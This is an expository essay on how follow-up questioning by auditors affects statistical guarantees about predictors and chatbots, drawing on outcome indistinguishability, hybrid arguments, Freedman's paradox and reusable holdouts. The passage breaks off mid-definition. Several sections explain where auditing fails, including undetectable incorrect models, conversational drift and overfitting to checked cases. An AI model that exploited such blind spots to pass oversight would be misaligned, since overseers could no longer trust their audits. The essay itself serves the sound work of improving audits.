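# Follow-Up Questioning by Overseers and the Theory of Adaptive Data Analysis

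## What does it mean to test a system with follow-up questions?

Follow-up questioning means choosing each question based on the answers so far. Most people who check a system by hand work this way, whether the system is an accounting program or a chatbot. Much of the theory of testing, however, assumes that the questioner writes down all the questions before seeing any answers. Statisticians and cryptographers have both asked how far a clean result can be trusted when the questions depend on earlier answers. The two fields use different terms, and a single case helps to show how they correspond.

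A hospital has a program that reads a patient's file and outputs the probability that the patient will be alive in five years. A reviewer who has to decide whether the hospital can rely on it enters the file of an 81-year-old man with a late-stage tumour and gets 70 percent, which seems high. So she enters the same file with the age changed to 61. If the output barely changes, she will suspect that the program makes little use of age, and her third question will be about age too. If the first output had been 15 percent, she would have asked about something else. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same case, in which a medical board audits a survival program and may want to see its output for patients who resemble those in the board's files but are not among them.

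The reviewer is the overseer, the person who questions a system and judges it from the answers. The transcript is the full record of her questions and the answers so far. Her questions are non-adaptive if she fixes all of them beforehand, and adaptive if she chooses any of them after seeing earlier answers. When questions are adaptive, question t is a function of the first t − 1 exchanges. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define an auditor's strategy in the same way, as a function from the results so far to the group of cases that the auditor samples next. A rule written in advance ("if the number is above 50 percent, ask about age") still produces adaptive questions, because the second question depends on the first answer.

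Deciding when to stop is also adaptive. According to Zhou and colleagues, people who evaluate AI systems commonly assemble perhaps 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way which to label next and when they have seen enough. Someone who recomputes a p-value (the usual measure of how surprising the data would be if nothing were wrong) after every case and may stop at any moment is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Human auditors of chatbots have at least as much freedom. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 auditors probed conversational shopping assistants and decided for themselves what to test and how to continue each exchange.

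### Passing a class of tests

A test, or distinguisher, is a procedure that takes data or answers and outputs a verdict, usually yes or no. In the survival case, its input is a patient's file paired with an outcome. Someone draws a patient at random and attaches either the real outcome or one simulated from the program's prediction. The simulated outcome is a weighted coin toss, so a patient with a predicted 70 percent chance of survival comes out "alive" seven times in ten. The pair has no label showing which kind of outcome was attached.

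The advantage of a test is the difference between the probability that it outputs yes on the real pairs and the probability that it outputs yes on the imitations. A test class is the set of tests for which somebody states a guarantee. A predictor passes a class A at level ε if, for every test T in A,

−ε ≤ Pr[T(patient, real outcome) = yes] − Pr[T(patient, predicted outcome) = yes] ≤ ε.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues call this property outcome indistinguishability. The test "the patient is over 80 and alive" outputs yes on some real pairs and some imitations. All that matters is whether it outputs yes about equally often on both, so a yes is no better than a no.

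Suppose, for example, that patients over 80 make up 10 percent of the population, and that the program predicts a 40 percent chance of survival for them on average, but only 25 percent survive. The test "over 80 and alive" then outputs yes on 2.5 percent of real pairs and 4 percent of imitations. The test's advantage is 1.5 percentage points, so the program passes it at ε = 0.02, even though the program's average prediction for the group is off by 15 points. In general, the error in a group's average prediction equals the test's advantage divided by the group's share of the population.

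This limit is a problem for a reviewer with a hunch, because follow-up questions tend to narrow the group she is asking about. Suppose she moves from patients over 80 to men over 80 with a late-stage tumour and no heart disease, who make up 1 percent of all patients. No error in that group, however large, can give the corresponding test an advantage above 0.01. A guarantee at level 0.02 therefore rules out no error in this group, even if the test belongs to the class. Zhou and colleagues make the limit explicit by defining a failure mode as a group above a stated minimum share of the population on which the average score falls below a threshold. A reviewer who cares about rare patients has to ask for a smaller ε or for a separate guarantee for each group.

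### Why the class has limits

Dwork, Kim and colleagues consider requiring the program to pass every conceivable test. For any set of patients, there is a test that outputs yes when the patient belongs to the set and survived. If the class contains such a test for every possible set, only predictors close to the truth can pass. For the set of all patients for whom the program's number is too high, the test's advantage equals the program's total overestimate, averaged over the population, so this overestimate is at most ε. The same bound holds for the underestimates, so the average error is at most 2ε.

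Nobody can run this class of tests. To pick the damaging test, the reviewer would need a list of the patients whose numbers are too high, which is what she was trying to find out. She can't try every test either, because there are too many. Even if each file has only ten yes-or-no entries, there are 1,024 possible files and 2 to the power 1,024 possible sets of them, a number with 309 digits. Most of these sets can't be described in much less space than it takes to list their members.

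So guarantees cover only tests that someone could feasibly carry out, and a program can pass all of these and still be wrong. Dwork, Kim and colleagues imagine a population in which half of the individuals are certain to have one outcome and half the other, and no efficient procedure can tell the halves apart. In the hospital, this might mean that a pattern in the genome determines each patient's outcome, but no feasible computation can find it. A program that outputs 50 percent for everybody then passes every efficient test, though it is wrong by 50 points about every patient. The paper offers two readings of this. The generous one is that 50 percent is the best understanding that anyone with limited computing power could reach. The other is that it is possible to learn "an *incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". Both seem right, and which matters more depends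 on the question. Passing is reassuring if the hospital wants forecasts as good as anyone can feasibly make, but it doesn't establish whether the 70 percent for the man of 81 is correct, which the reviewer may want to know.

Cryptographers were the first to think this way. According to Goldreich's *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory* (2019), people originally judged pseudorandom generators (algorithms that stretch a short random string into a long one that should look random) by running an ad hoc collection of statistical tests on the output. This was a serious weakness in cryptography, where an adversary will probably attack in ways that no collection of natural tests covers. Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao replaced the collection with the class of all procedures that run in feasible time, and required that none of them do noticeably better than chance.

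Goldreich illustrates the idea with a coin toss. Alice flips a coin, and Bob has to guess the result while it is still in the air. With the naked eye, he is right half the time. Instruments that record the coin's motion exactly don't improve his odds if he can't process the readings before it lands. If the instruments are connected to a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion, he may do much better. The coin behaves the same way in each case, and Goldreich concludes that an event's randomness is relative to the observer's information and computing resources.

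The reviewer's verdict is relative in the same sense. Her report of "no fault found" justifies only the claim that this class of tests can find no fault, and a colleague with the same files and a more powerful computer may still find one. An established fault, however, remains a fault whichever class of tests revealed it. Zhou and colleagues build their framework around this asymmetry, since finding one failure mode proves that a system is not robust, while passing a targeted set of tests does not prove that it is.

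The guarantee in these definitions holds only for a class of algorithms chosen in advance, which matters for follow-up questions. Goldreich refers to algorithms from "a predetermined class of interest", and *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) likewise uses a "predetermined class of distinguishers". It is far from obvious that a person who follows her curiosity belongs to any class that a developer could name in advance.

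### What the next question depends on

The 70 percent for the man of 81 can lead the reviewer to do three things. People often call all of them "adaptive testing", but they threaten different guarantees.

She may choose another test. Suppose the developers have shown that the program passes every test that uses one entry in the file together with the outcome. Her suspicion is about old men, so testing it takes two entries, age and sex. Suppose also that there are four groups of equal size, and that the program's average is 15 points too high for old men and young women and 15 points too low for old women and young men. These errors cancel within each age group and within each sex, so any test that uses only age or only sex has an advantage of exactly zero. The test "old, male and alive" has an advantage of 3.75 points. The risk here is to coverage, because the developers' claim was true but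 the earlier answers led her to a test outside the class it covered.

She may also reuse the same checked cases, the finite sample of patients whose true outcomes she knows. The definition above concerns probabilities over a whole population, which she can only estimate from a sample. If she fixes a question before opening 200 files, a survival rate in the sample will usually lie within about 7 percentage points of the rate in the population. That margin applies only if her question does not depend on which patients happened to be in the sample. If she notices while reading that patients admitted in winter did worse than predicted, and then uses the same 200 files to check whether this is true in general, the margin no longer applies. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a general mismatch between the theory of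 statistical inference, which assumes that hypotheses are chosen before the data are gathered, and scientific practice, in which new hypotheses come from exploring existing data. Her estimates may therefore be inaccurate, and she may see a fault in the program that exists only in her sample, or miss a real one that her sample happens to hide.

Or she may query the system again. The survival program is a fixed function, so the man of 81 gets 70 percent whatever she asked before, and with a further query she only learns more about that function. How much more depends on what kind of access she has. The definition of passing a class relies on this, since it treats a predictor as a rule that assigns one number to each file. A system that holds a conversation fits the definition less well, because its answer depends on the transcript as well as the file.

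The dependence is easy to measure in current language models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models 414 tasks in programming, database queries, tool use and school mathematics, and revealed each task over several messages. In one condition, the simulated user also asked two clarifying questions about a requirement already stated. The questions changed neither the task nor the correct answer, yet mean accuracy fell from 55.43 to 51.00 percent. Results varied widely. One model, Sonnet 5, dropped from 88 to 58 percent on the programming tasks but rose from about 42 to 46 percent on the database queries. Subtracting the same few points from every score therefore would not correct for the effect.

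Other work on older and smaller models found similar results. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that occurred more than once in a set of 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model, and a non-negligible share of them got different kinds of answer in different conversations. The wording of the follow-up also matters. In *Not One Belief* (2026), simply asking again corrected almost no wrong answers, while saying only "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without moving them towards any particular alternative. A reviewer who replies "are you sure?" to a surprising number may therefore cause the instability she then records as a finding.

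With a conversational system, it is unclear which answers the guarantee covers. Suppose the hospital replaces its program with a chatbot, and the developers show that the chatbot's opening answers pass a class A at level ε. Their result applies to the function that takes a file and an empty transcript. The same software produces the third answer in a conversation, but from an input that the reviewer has partly written, so the result does not cover that answer.

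In a real audit these things happen together, often within a minute. The reviewer gets an odd number from the chatbot, asks about a similar patient in the same session, forms a theory about old men, and checks it against the same files that made her suspicious. She can separate these effects to some extent. Drawing new files for each question avoids reusing checked cases, and opening a new session for each question removes the influence of the transcript. Neither changes which tests occur to her. If the doctors are going to use the chatbot in long conversations, opening new sessions also means she is testing answers other than the ones they will act on.

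## When does the order of the questions make no difference?

A guarantee still holds when the reviewer chooses her next test based on earlier answers if it already covered every test she might have chosen. Many guarantees seem to meet this condition but don't.

Suppose she has n checked cases and uses them to estimate how often each test in a class outputs yes in the whole population. A statistician could promise her one of two things:

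- For each test in the class, the estimate is within 7 points of the truth with probability 95 percent.
- With probability 95 percent, the estimates for all the tests in the class are within 7 points of the truth at once.

Under the first guarantee, which is per-test, each test can mislead on 5 percent of samples. If those samples differ from test to test, every sample may be misleading for some test. Under the second, which is uniform, the misleading samples for all tests in the class fall within the same 5 percent, so the reviewer can't find a misleading test on the other 95 percent.

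An artificial class of tests shows how much the two can differ. The hospital has treated a million patients, and for every list of 200 admission numbers the class contains the test "this patient is on the list". Any list she writes down before opening the files covers 0.02 percent of the patients, and a random sample of 200 files will almost certainly include at most one of them, so the per-test guarantee easily holds. But if she opens the 200 files and copies out their admission numbers, the test for that list outputs yes on 100 percent of her sample and 0.02 percent of the population. She can construct such a test from any sample, and she needs only one follow-up to do it.

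The margin fails here because the analyst's question depends on the sample, as it did with the patients admitted in winter. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that this dependence doesn't matter if the sample is large enough to make every test in a class of bounded complexity accurate at once. The analyst may then choose tests within the class adaptively or non-adaptively, and may even look at the data first, because on a good sample all the estimates are accurate regardless of how she chose them.

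Outcome indistinguishability is already uniform in this sense, since it covers every test in A at once. A reviewer who explores A before choosing one test to run on a new patient gains no advantage from the exploration. Further argument is needed only when her verdict depends on several answers.

### How many files a uniform guarantee takes

For a finite class of tests, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that with n files the estimate for one fixed test is off by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−2nτ²). With M tests, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than τ is at most M times as large (the union bound). Setting 2M·exp(−2nτ²) to 0.05 and τ to 0.07 gives about 380 files for one test, 1,080 for a thousand tests and 1,790 for a million. The figure for one test is higher than the earlier 200 because the inequality is more conservative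 than the rule of thumb used there. The number of files grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) uses the same reasoning for an algorithm that repeatedly audits and corrects a predictor, and gets roughly log(|A|t)/ε² samples in each of t rounds, where |A| is the number of tests.

The union bound is useless for an infinite class, such as the tests "older than a" for every age a. But on 200 patients of different ages, these tests can produce only 201 patterns of yes and no, because each test outputs yes on everyone above some age and no on the rest. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how varied the patterns from a class can be. A class shatters a set of patients if its tests can produce every possible pattern of yes and no on that set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set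 the class shatters. It is 1 for the tests "older than a", since none of them outputs yes on a patient of 60 and no on one of 70. It is 2 for the tests "aged between a and b", since none of them outputs yes on patients of 60 and 80 and no on one of 70.

A finite VC dimension is enough for a uniform guarantee over any population, as *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy* (2020) notes in citing this standard result. The worst error in a class of dimension d shrinks roughly as the square root of d/n, so the sample must be much larger than d. The lists of 200 admission numbers have dimension 200, which is why a sample of 200 files did not prevent large errors. Results in which adaptive questioning necessarily increases the error also rely on a large supply of possible questions. *A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg, 2016)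 states its result for the case in which "the query space is rich enough".

If nobody can limit the class, limiting the answers may still help. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe that k bits of earlier answers can lead to at most 2^k different next steps. If each of these steps would fail with probability at most β when fixed in advance, the step the analyst actually takes fails with probability at most 2^k·β. With β at one in a million, ten yes-or-no answers raise this bound to about one in a thousand, and twenty raise it above 1, where it no longer guarantees anything. The bound is therefore no help with the reviewer who copied out 200 admission numbers, who had received about 4,000 bits.

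### A new patient for every question

Suppose the program passes a class A of tests at level ε, and the reviewer draws a new patient for every question. In each round she uses everything she has seen so far to choose a test from A, then runs it on the new patient and the attached outcome. She learns only the verdict, yes or no. The outcomes in the session are either all real or all generated from the program's predictions, and after k rounds she guesses which.

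The standard way to bound her advantage is a hybrid argument, which converts the real session into the simulated one round by round. In hybrid j, the first j rounds use simulated outcomes and the rest use real ones. So hybrid 0 is the real session, hybrid k is the simulated one, and hybrids j − 1 and j differ only in round j.

Take any transcript of the first j − 1 rounds. It is equally likely in the two hybrids, and it determines which test T the reviewer runs next. (If she tosses coins to decide, count the results as part of the transcript.) Since T is in A, it outputs yes with some probability p on the real pair and q on the simulated one, and p and q differ by at most ε. Write g(yes) and g(no) for the probabilities that she ends by saying "real" after each verdict. These are the same in both hybrids, because the later patients are new and the later rounds are identical. The switch in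 round j therefore changes the probability of her final answer by

(g(yes) − g(no)) × (p − q),

which is at most ε in size. Adding up the k switches gives a total of at most kε.

With ε = 0.01 and k = 20, the bound is 0.20. If real and simulated sessions are equally common, she can identify them correctly at most 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The bound is the same whether she fixes her twenty tests beforehand or chooses each one in response to earlier answers, because the proof requires only that her next test be in A after every possible transcript.

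The bound is nearly tight for some tests and loose for others. If a test outputs yes on 1 percent of real pairs and never on simulated ones, then twenty rounds on real pairs produce at least one yes with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18, which is the largest advantage she can achieve. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gives the corresponding inequality for k independent samples, using 1 − (1 − d)^k as a sharper bound than k·d, where d is the largest advantage any test can have on one sample. But if a test outputs yes on 50 percent of simulated pairs and 51 percent of real ones, chance variation hides most of the difference, and counting the yeses over twenty rounds gives an advantage of only about 0.035.

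The one-bit verdicts matter because a reviewer who compares all twenty files at once is running one test on twenty patients, which doesn't necessarily break up into twenty tests from A. Dwork and colleagues handle this case in their work on outcome indistinguishability. They turn a test on m patients into a test on one patient by generating the other m − 1 cases themselves and putting the new one in the remaining place. If the original test has advantage ε, the one-patient test has advantage at least ε/m on average over the places. This contradicts the guarantee only if the class contains the one-patient test, with the other cases written into it. Some natural classes, such as tests that use only age, don't contain it because their tests can't include nineteen other files.

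### Several questions about the same patient

A reviewer often asks several questions about one file. She might ask whether the patient is over 80, then whether the tumour is late-stage if he is, or whether he has heart disease if he isn't, and finally whether he is alive. Each question may be a test in A, but her verdict depends on several answers together, so it is a new test. This test is a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question and each path from top to bottom is a conjunction of answers, such as "over 80, late-stage and alive".

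Passing every individual question may guarantee nothing about the tree. Suppose that half the patients take drug A and, independently, half take drug B. Patients who take exactly one of the drugs are alive after five years, while those who take both or neither die, so survival is the exclusive or (parity) of the two entries. The program outputs 50 percent for everybody.

Any test that uses only one of the two entries and the outcome has zero advantage, because the errors cancel as in the earlier example of age and sex. The test "alive if and only if he takes exactly one drug" outputs yes on every real pair and on half of the simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.5, and the program is wrong by 50 points about every patient. Anyone with both entries can find this fault, unlike the earlier hidden genetic pattern, which no feasible computation could find.

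The guarantee failed because the reviewer combined the answers, not because she asked follow-up questions. She would catch the error just as surely by filling in the same fixed form for each patient, with three boxes (drug A, drug B, alive). The developers also gain little by moving from single entries to pairs or triples. If there are ten drugs and patients survive when they take an odd number of them, every test that uses nine of the ten drug entries and the outcome has zero advantage, while the test that uses all ten has an advantage of 0.5.

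The guarantee carries over, with a weaker bound, if the class contains the conjunction for every path. A tree with k yes-or-no questions has at most 2^k paths, and each patient follows exactly one. The tree's probability of outputting yes is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in yes, so its advantage is at most ε times the number of those paths. If more than half of the paths end in yes, the same argument works with the paths that end in no, because the probabilities of yes and no sum to 1 and so differ between real and simulated pairs by the same amount. The advantage is therefore at most 2^(k−1)·ε.

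| Questions about one patient (k) | Bound at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.28, which is no limit at all |

A more careful proof would not remove the exponential factor. With four drugs and the same odd-number rule, five questions (the four entries and the outcome) give 32 paths. Each path has an advantage of exactly 1/32, and the advantages of the 16 paths that fit the rule add up to 0.5, the most the bound allows.

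At ε = 0.01 she can ask about twenty fresh patients and stay within 0.20, but the same assurance for twenty questions about one patient would require an ε of about 0.0000004. An answer about one fresh patient carries no information about the next, so the discrepancies at most add up. When all the questions are about a single patient, the fault may lie entirely in how the answers combine, as it did with the drugs.

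A fixed list of five questions also has 32 possible combinations of answers, and the same factor of 16 applies. Adaptivity changes which conjunctions the class must contain. Conjunctions of the five listed questions are enough for a fixed list, but if the reviewer can choose any question at each step, the class must contain conjunctions of any five tests she might choose, which is a much stronger requirement on the developers.

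### Replacing follow-ups with a longer list

So far the questions have been tests on a patient and an outcome. The reviewer may also ask the program itself questions, such as "is the output for this file above 50 percent?" If the program is a fixed function with no memory, a long enough list of questions written in advance can completely replace her follow-ups.

Suppose a reviewer asks yes-or-no questions and chooses each one according to the answers so far. There is one first question, at most two possible second questions, at most four possible third questions, and so on, so k rounds contain at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 different questions. Someone can ask all of them in advance, use the recorded answers to pick out the ones the reviewer would have asked, and reach the same verdict. *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (Canonne and Gur, 2017) cites this as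 a well-known fact about yes-or-no queries. Three rounds require up to 7 questions, ten require up to 1,023, and twenty require up to just over a million. The number grows faster when each question has more possible answers. If the program outputs a whole percentage from 0 to 100, three rounds already require up to 10,303 questions.

Sometimes the full list is unavoidable. Suppose that, for a given file, the program's output only falls as the patient's age rises, and the reviewer wants the first age from 1 to 127 at which it drops below 50 percent, if there is one. She can find it in 7 questions by halving the range each time. A fixed list must contain all 127 (2^7 − 1) ages, because if one were missing, she couldn't tell two of the possible answers apart.

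In other problems follow-ups save much less. Canonne and Gur work in property testing, where an algorithm reads a few entries of a large object and decides whether the object has some property or is far from having it. For properties defined by linear equations, adaptive queries save little or nothing. For dense graphs, where a query reveals whether two points are joined, about q² queries fixed in advance can always replace q adaptive ones. But in networks where each point has only a few neighbours, adaptive queries can save much more. Some properties of these networks, including whether the network is connected, can be tested with a number of adaptive queries that doesn't depend on the network's size n, while queries fixed in advance must number at least on the order of the square root of n.

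Canonne and Gur's own theorem shows that a single round of revision can matter. It uses a list of n numbers in which the first entry gives the position of the next entry to read, that one gives the position of another, and so on. The question is whether the number at the end of this chain is even. Following the chain takes one look-up per link. From this problem they construct, for each k up to nearly n, a property that an algorithm can test with about k queries if it may revise its questions k times, but that takes a number of queries proportional to n if it may revise them only k − 1 times. They still mention a practical reason to prefer fixed lists, which is that a laboratory can run a long list in parallel when each query is an experiment that takes hours.

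All of this concerns how many questions an overseer needs to ask. If a program's answers are fixed, a long enough list of questions written in advance will reveal everything that follow-ups would. Such a list can't replace follow-ups for a chatbot, because its answers also depend on the earlier conversation.

Dwork and colleagues use a related device in their work on outcome indistinguishability. Suppose a reviewer queries the program for as long as she likes, keeps t bits of notes, and loses access before she sees the patient and outcome she has to judge. Each possible set of notes can be written into a fixed test, so 2^t fixed tests can replace her. The replacement no longer works if she can query the program on similar patients after seeing the case, and Dwork and colleagues attribute the extra power of querying the program to these later queries.

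### Classes that contain their own follow-ups

These conversions are unnecessary if the class is closed under adaptive combination, meaning that whenever a reviewer picks tests from the class one after another and combines their results, the combined test is also in the class. The guarantee then covers her whole line of questioning about a patient at the original ε, without a factor of 2^(k−1).

The class of all procedures that run in feasible time, which cryptographers use, has this property, because combining a feasible number of feasible tests with a feasible rule for choosing among them gives another feasible procedure. Classes with an exact limit on size usually don't have it. Suppose that A contains every circuit with at most s logic gates. A circuit for a tree five questions deep may have to contain 31 different tests, so a guarantee for circuits of size s doesn't cover it, but a guarantee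 for size slightly more than 31s does. The class of tests of the form "older than a" also lacks the property, since two such tests together can define an age range, and further questions can join separate ranges.

Small closed classes also exist. Divide the patients into ten age bands and record whether each patient is alive, which gives 20 cells, and let the class contain every test that depends only on a patient's cell. There are 2^20 such tests, about a million. If the reviewer combines these tests in any sequence, her verdict still depends only on the cell, so it is one of the million. By the earlier calculation, about 1,800 files make all of them accurate to within 7 points at once, with probability 95 percent, so she can ask any number of questions about age band and survival. This guarantee doesn't cover questions about sex. Adding sex doubles the number of cells to 40 and raises the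 number of tests to about a trillion, which requires about 3,200 files. Each further yes-or-no entry doubles the number of cells again, and before long it also roughly doubles the number of files required.

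## Why can reusing the same checked cases mislead a questioner?

The reviewer who asks only about age bands and survival can reuse her 1,800 files indefinitely, because they are enough to make every test she might choose accurate at once. Most overseers reuse their files even though they can't list the tests they might choose. The theory of adaptive data analysis deals with this situation, and its terms also apply to oversight.

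The sample is the set of checked cases. A statistical query is a request for the average of some score between 0 and 1 over the whole population, and the overseer makes one whenever she asks how often something happens. For example, a patient might score 1 if the program gave him better than even odds of surviving and he died, and 0 otherwise. The overseer is the analyst, and the mechanism is whoever or whatever reports the average score, such as a colleague who keeps the files, a script or a public leaderboard. If the overseer opens the files herself, she is both analyst and mechanism.

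Developers can also be analysts. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a company that tests each improvement to a system on an internal benchmark before deploying it. Each score influences the next version, so the benchmark may eventually stop showing how well the system does on new cases. Here the error makes the system look better than it is, whereas a reviewer who searches for faults is more likely to find some that aren't there.

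### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman published a simulation of this problem. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, then treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible explanations. Because the numbers were random, none of the 50 had any real connection with the outcome. He then fitted a linear regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the other columns. He kept the columns with a p-value below 0.25 and fitted a second regression using only those columns and the same 100 rows.

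Freedman ran the simulation 10 times, and the statistics blogger Alexej (2017) ran it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox*. In the first regression, the equation accounted for 50 percent of the variation in the outcome on average, as expected from 50 columns of noise with 100 rows. The F-test, which compares an equation's fit with the fit that noise would produce, gave an average p-value of 0.50. In the second regression, the share fell to 31 percent, but the F statistic rose from 1.05 to 3.28 and the average p-value dropped to 0.011. Anyone who saw only the second regression would conclude that some of the columns predict the outcome.

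About a quarter of the noise columns, 12 or 13 of them, pass the first cut. If Freedman had picked that many columns before generating the numbers, they would have explained about 12.5 percent of the variation, and the F-test compares the 31 percent with this figure. But he picked them because they happened to correlate with the outcome in these 100 rows, and the test doesn't adjust for the 37 or 38 columns he dropped.

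A stricter significance threshold doesn't solve the problem. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, ran an automatic procedure on 40 rows and 20 columns of noise, adding and removing columns at a p-value of 0.15. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the surviving columns contained the true value, zero, only 41.9 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.05, the figure falls to 0 percent, because a column then survives only if its interval excludes zero. They also tried a column with a real but weak effect of 0.05. When the procedure selected this column, it estimated the effect at 0.168 on average, more than three times its true size. A reviewer who follows up whatever looks worst in her files should expect a similar bias, with even real faults tending to look bigger than they are.

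Statisticians have corrections for many procedures in which an analyst first selects variables and then fits a model to them. Dwork and colleagues point out that most of these corrections cover only a single round of adaptivity in a specific procedure. Such corrections don't help a reviewer who freely chooses each new question based on the last answer.

### A majority vote among useless rules

Yes-or-no rules can produce the same effect and make the size of the error easier to calculate. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each patient survives, and the program correctly outputs 50 percent for everybody. A colleague holds 1,000 checked files. The reviewer suspects the program has missed a pattern, so she makes up 100 rules that predict survival at random, for instance by scrambling the admission number and seeing whether the result is odd. For each rule, she asks her colleague how often the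 prediction agrees with the outcome. If a rule agrees less than half the time, she reverses it. She then combines the 100 rules by majority vote, tossing a coin for ties, and asks how often the vote is right.

The vote is right about 60 percent of the time on these 1,000 files, and she reports that the program has overlooked a usable pattern. But the vote is right only 50 percent of the time on new patients.

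The calculation behind the 60 percent starts with a single rule. The number of files on which it agrees with the outcome has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √1000/2, or 15.8. On average, this number is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 12.6 files, from its mean. After the reversals, each rule therefore agrees with the outcome on about 512.6 of the 1,000 files.

Now take one file. About 51.26 of the 100 rules are right about it on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The vote is right if more than 50 are, and 50 is 1.26 below the mean, or 0.25 standard deviations. A normal distribution has 60 percent of its area above that point. With k rules and n files, the vote's expected score is

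Φ(√(2k/(πn))) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)·√(k/n),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x standard deviations above its mean, and the approximation holds when k is much smaller than n.

If the reviewer had fixed 101 questions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would have given her a 6.4-point margin of error for all of them with 95 percent probability, since 2·101·exp(−2·1000·0.0644²) is 0.05. The vote's score is off by 10 points and varies by only about 1.2 points (one standard deviation) from one set of 1,000 files to another, so its error exceeds that margin almost every time.

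She would have avoided this problem by reporting her best rule. It scores about 54 percent, which is within the margin, because the bound covers all 100 rules and therefore whichever one she picks. That bound does not cover the vote, which was not one of the 100 rules. There are 2^100 possible votes, one for each way of reversing the rules, and the outcomes in the files determined which one she built. Luck raises each rule's score by only 1.3 points, but it raises all of them, so the effect accumulates in the vote. With 1,000 rules, the vote would score about 79 percent on the same files, while the margin for 1,001 fixed questions is only 7.3 points.

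The first 100 questions don't depend on one another, so one follow-up was enough to cause the error. Dwork and colleagues make the same point with a similar example, in which an analyst looks for a linear pattern in d columns of pure noise. She checks whether each column's sample average is positive or negative, then combines the columns using those signs. The combination's true average is zero, but its expected sample average is √(2d/(πn)), the same expression as in the formula for the vote.

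Keeping a holdout doesn't prevent this if the analyst uses it twice. In a simulation by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst had 10,000 training cases and a holdout of another 10,000. Each case had 10,000 attributes of random noise and a label decided by a coin toss. She kept only attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was right on over 63 percent of the holdout, although no classifier can do better than 50 percent on new cases. The holdout was useless for judging the classifier because she had already used it to choose the attributes. Cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data held back, would not have helped either, because she would still have been selecting and testing with the same data.

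### Counting what the answers reveal

Statisticians have long attributed such errors to the analyses that someone would have run if the data had come out differently. In principle, a questioner could correct for all of these analyses, but Dwork and colleagues note that this is often impractical, because she would have to work out every path her analysis might have taken.

The description-length argument needs only the number of paths, which is at most 2^b if the earlier answers total b bits. With Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this gives a margin of

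τ = √((ln(2/β) + b·ln 2) / (2n)),

where n is the number of checked cases and β is the accepted probability of failure. The reviewer's vote depended on 100 yes-or-no facts, namely whether each rule agreed with the outcome at least half the time. With b = 100, n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the margin is 19 points, which covers the vote's error of 10. The margin and the error both grow roughly as √(b/n), so the bound exaggerates the danger by a factor of only about two.

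The formula also shows how many answers a set of checked cases can support. With 10,000 cases and a tolerance of 5 points, the reviewer can receive about 65 yes-or-no answers. If she instead asks for exact counts of how many cases passed a test, she can receive only five, because each count has 10,001 possible values, or 13.3 bits.

These bits must include everything about the checked cases that influences her questions. A colleague who answers "below half" and adds that most of the failures were winter admissions has given her more than one bit. If she chooses a question because of someone else's published analysis of the same cases, the answers in that analysis count too. Queries to the program add no bits if the developers never used the checked cases, because its outputs then contain no information about which patients are in the sample. If they trained or tuned the program on those cases,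 its outputs may reveal something about the sample.

An overseer who reads the raw cases has received far more information than any of these counts allow. Ten yes-or-no entries and an outcome for each of 10,000 patients come to as many as 110,000 bits. At only about 29,000 bits, less than three per file, the margin reaches 100 points and so rules nothing out. Having a colleague answer her later questions with a plain yes or no doesn't fix this, because the questions may already depend on what she read. Many people who check AI systems by hand have the same problem, because they read the cases to get ideas and then count failures in the same cases.

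#### When most answers are unsurprising

A yes-or-no answer gives the overseer less than one bit of information if she can nearly always predict it. Dwork and colleagues use this fact in a procedure called SparseValidate. It answers any yes-or-no question about the checked cases, but stops after m questions or B "yes" answers, whichever comes first. The analyst tries to phrase her questions so that "yes" is rare.

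For the hospital, "yes" could be an alarm. The reviewer picks a test, such as "over 80 and alive", and works out from the program's predictions how often cases should meet it. She then asks whether the rate in the checked cases differs from this by more than 5 points. Suppose she allows herself 1,000 such questions and at most five alarms. The record of her answers can then take about 8.3 trillion forms, or 43 bits. With 10,000 checked cases, this gives a margin of 4.1 points for every question, compared with 18.7 points if she counted each answer as a full bit. An alarm therefore indicates a real discrepancy, though it may be as small as 0.9 points.

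The questions can be about things other than averages. For example, the reviewer could ask whether a model fitted to the checked cases picks out different risk factors from a model she fitted to other files. If a false alarm has probability at most β for each fixed question, it has probability at most m^B·β for the question she actually asks.

SparseValidate doesn't report the correct figure when it raises an alarm, and it stops early if the program is bad. Stopping early matters less to an overseer than to a scientist, since the overseer may need only five confirmed discrepancies to reject the program.

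#### Max-information

The length of an answer limits how much it can reveal, but a long answer may reveal very little, for instance if the mechanism has added enough random noise to it. Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information to measure what an answer reveals. Before the overseer hears anything, each possible sample has some probability. An answer makes some samples more probable and others less so. The max-information is the smallest k such that, for every sample s and every answer y,

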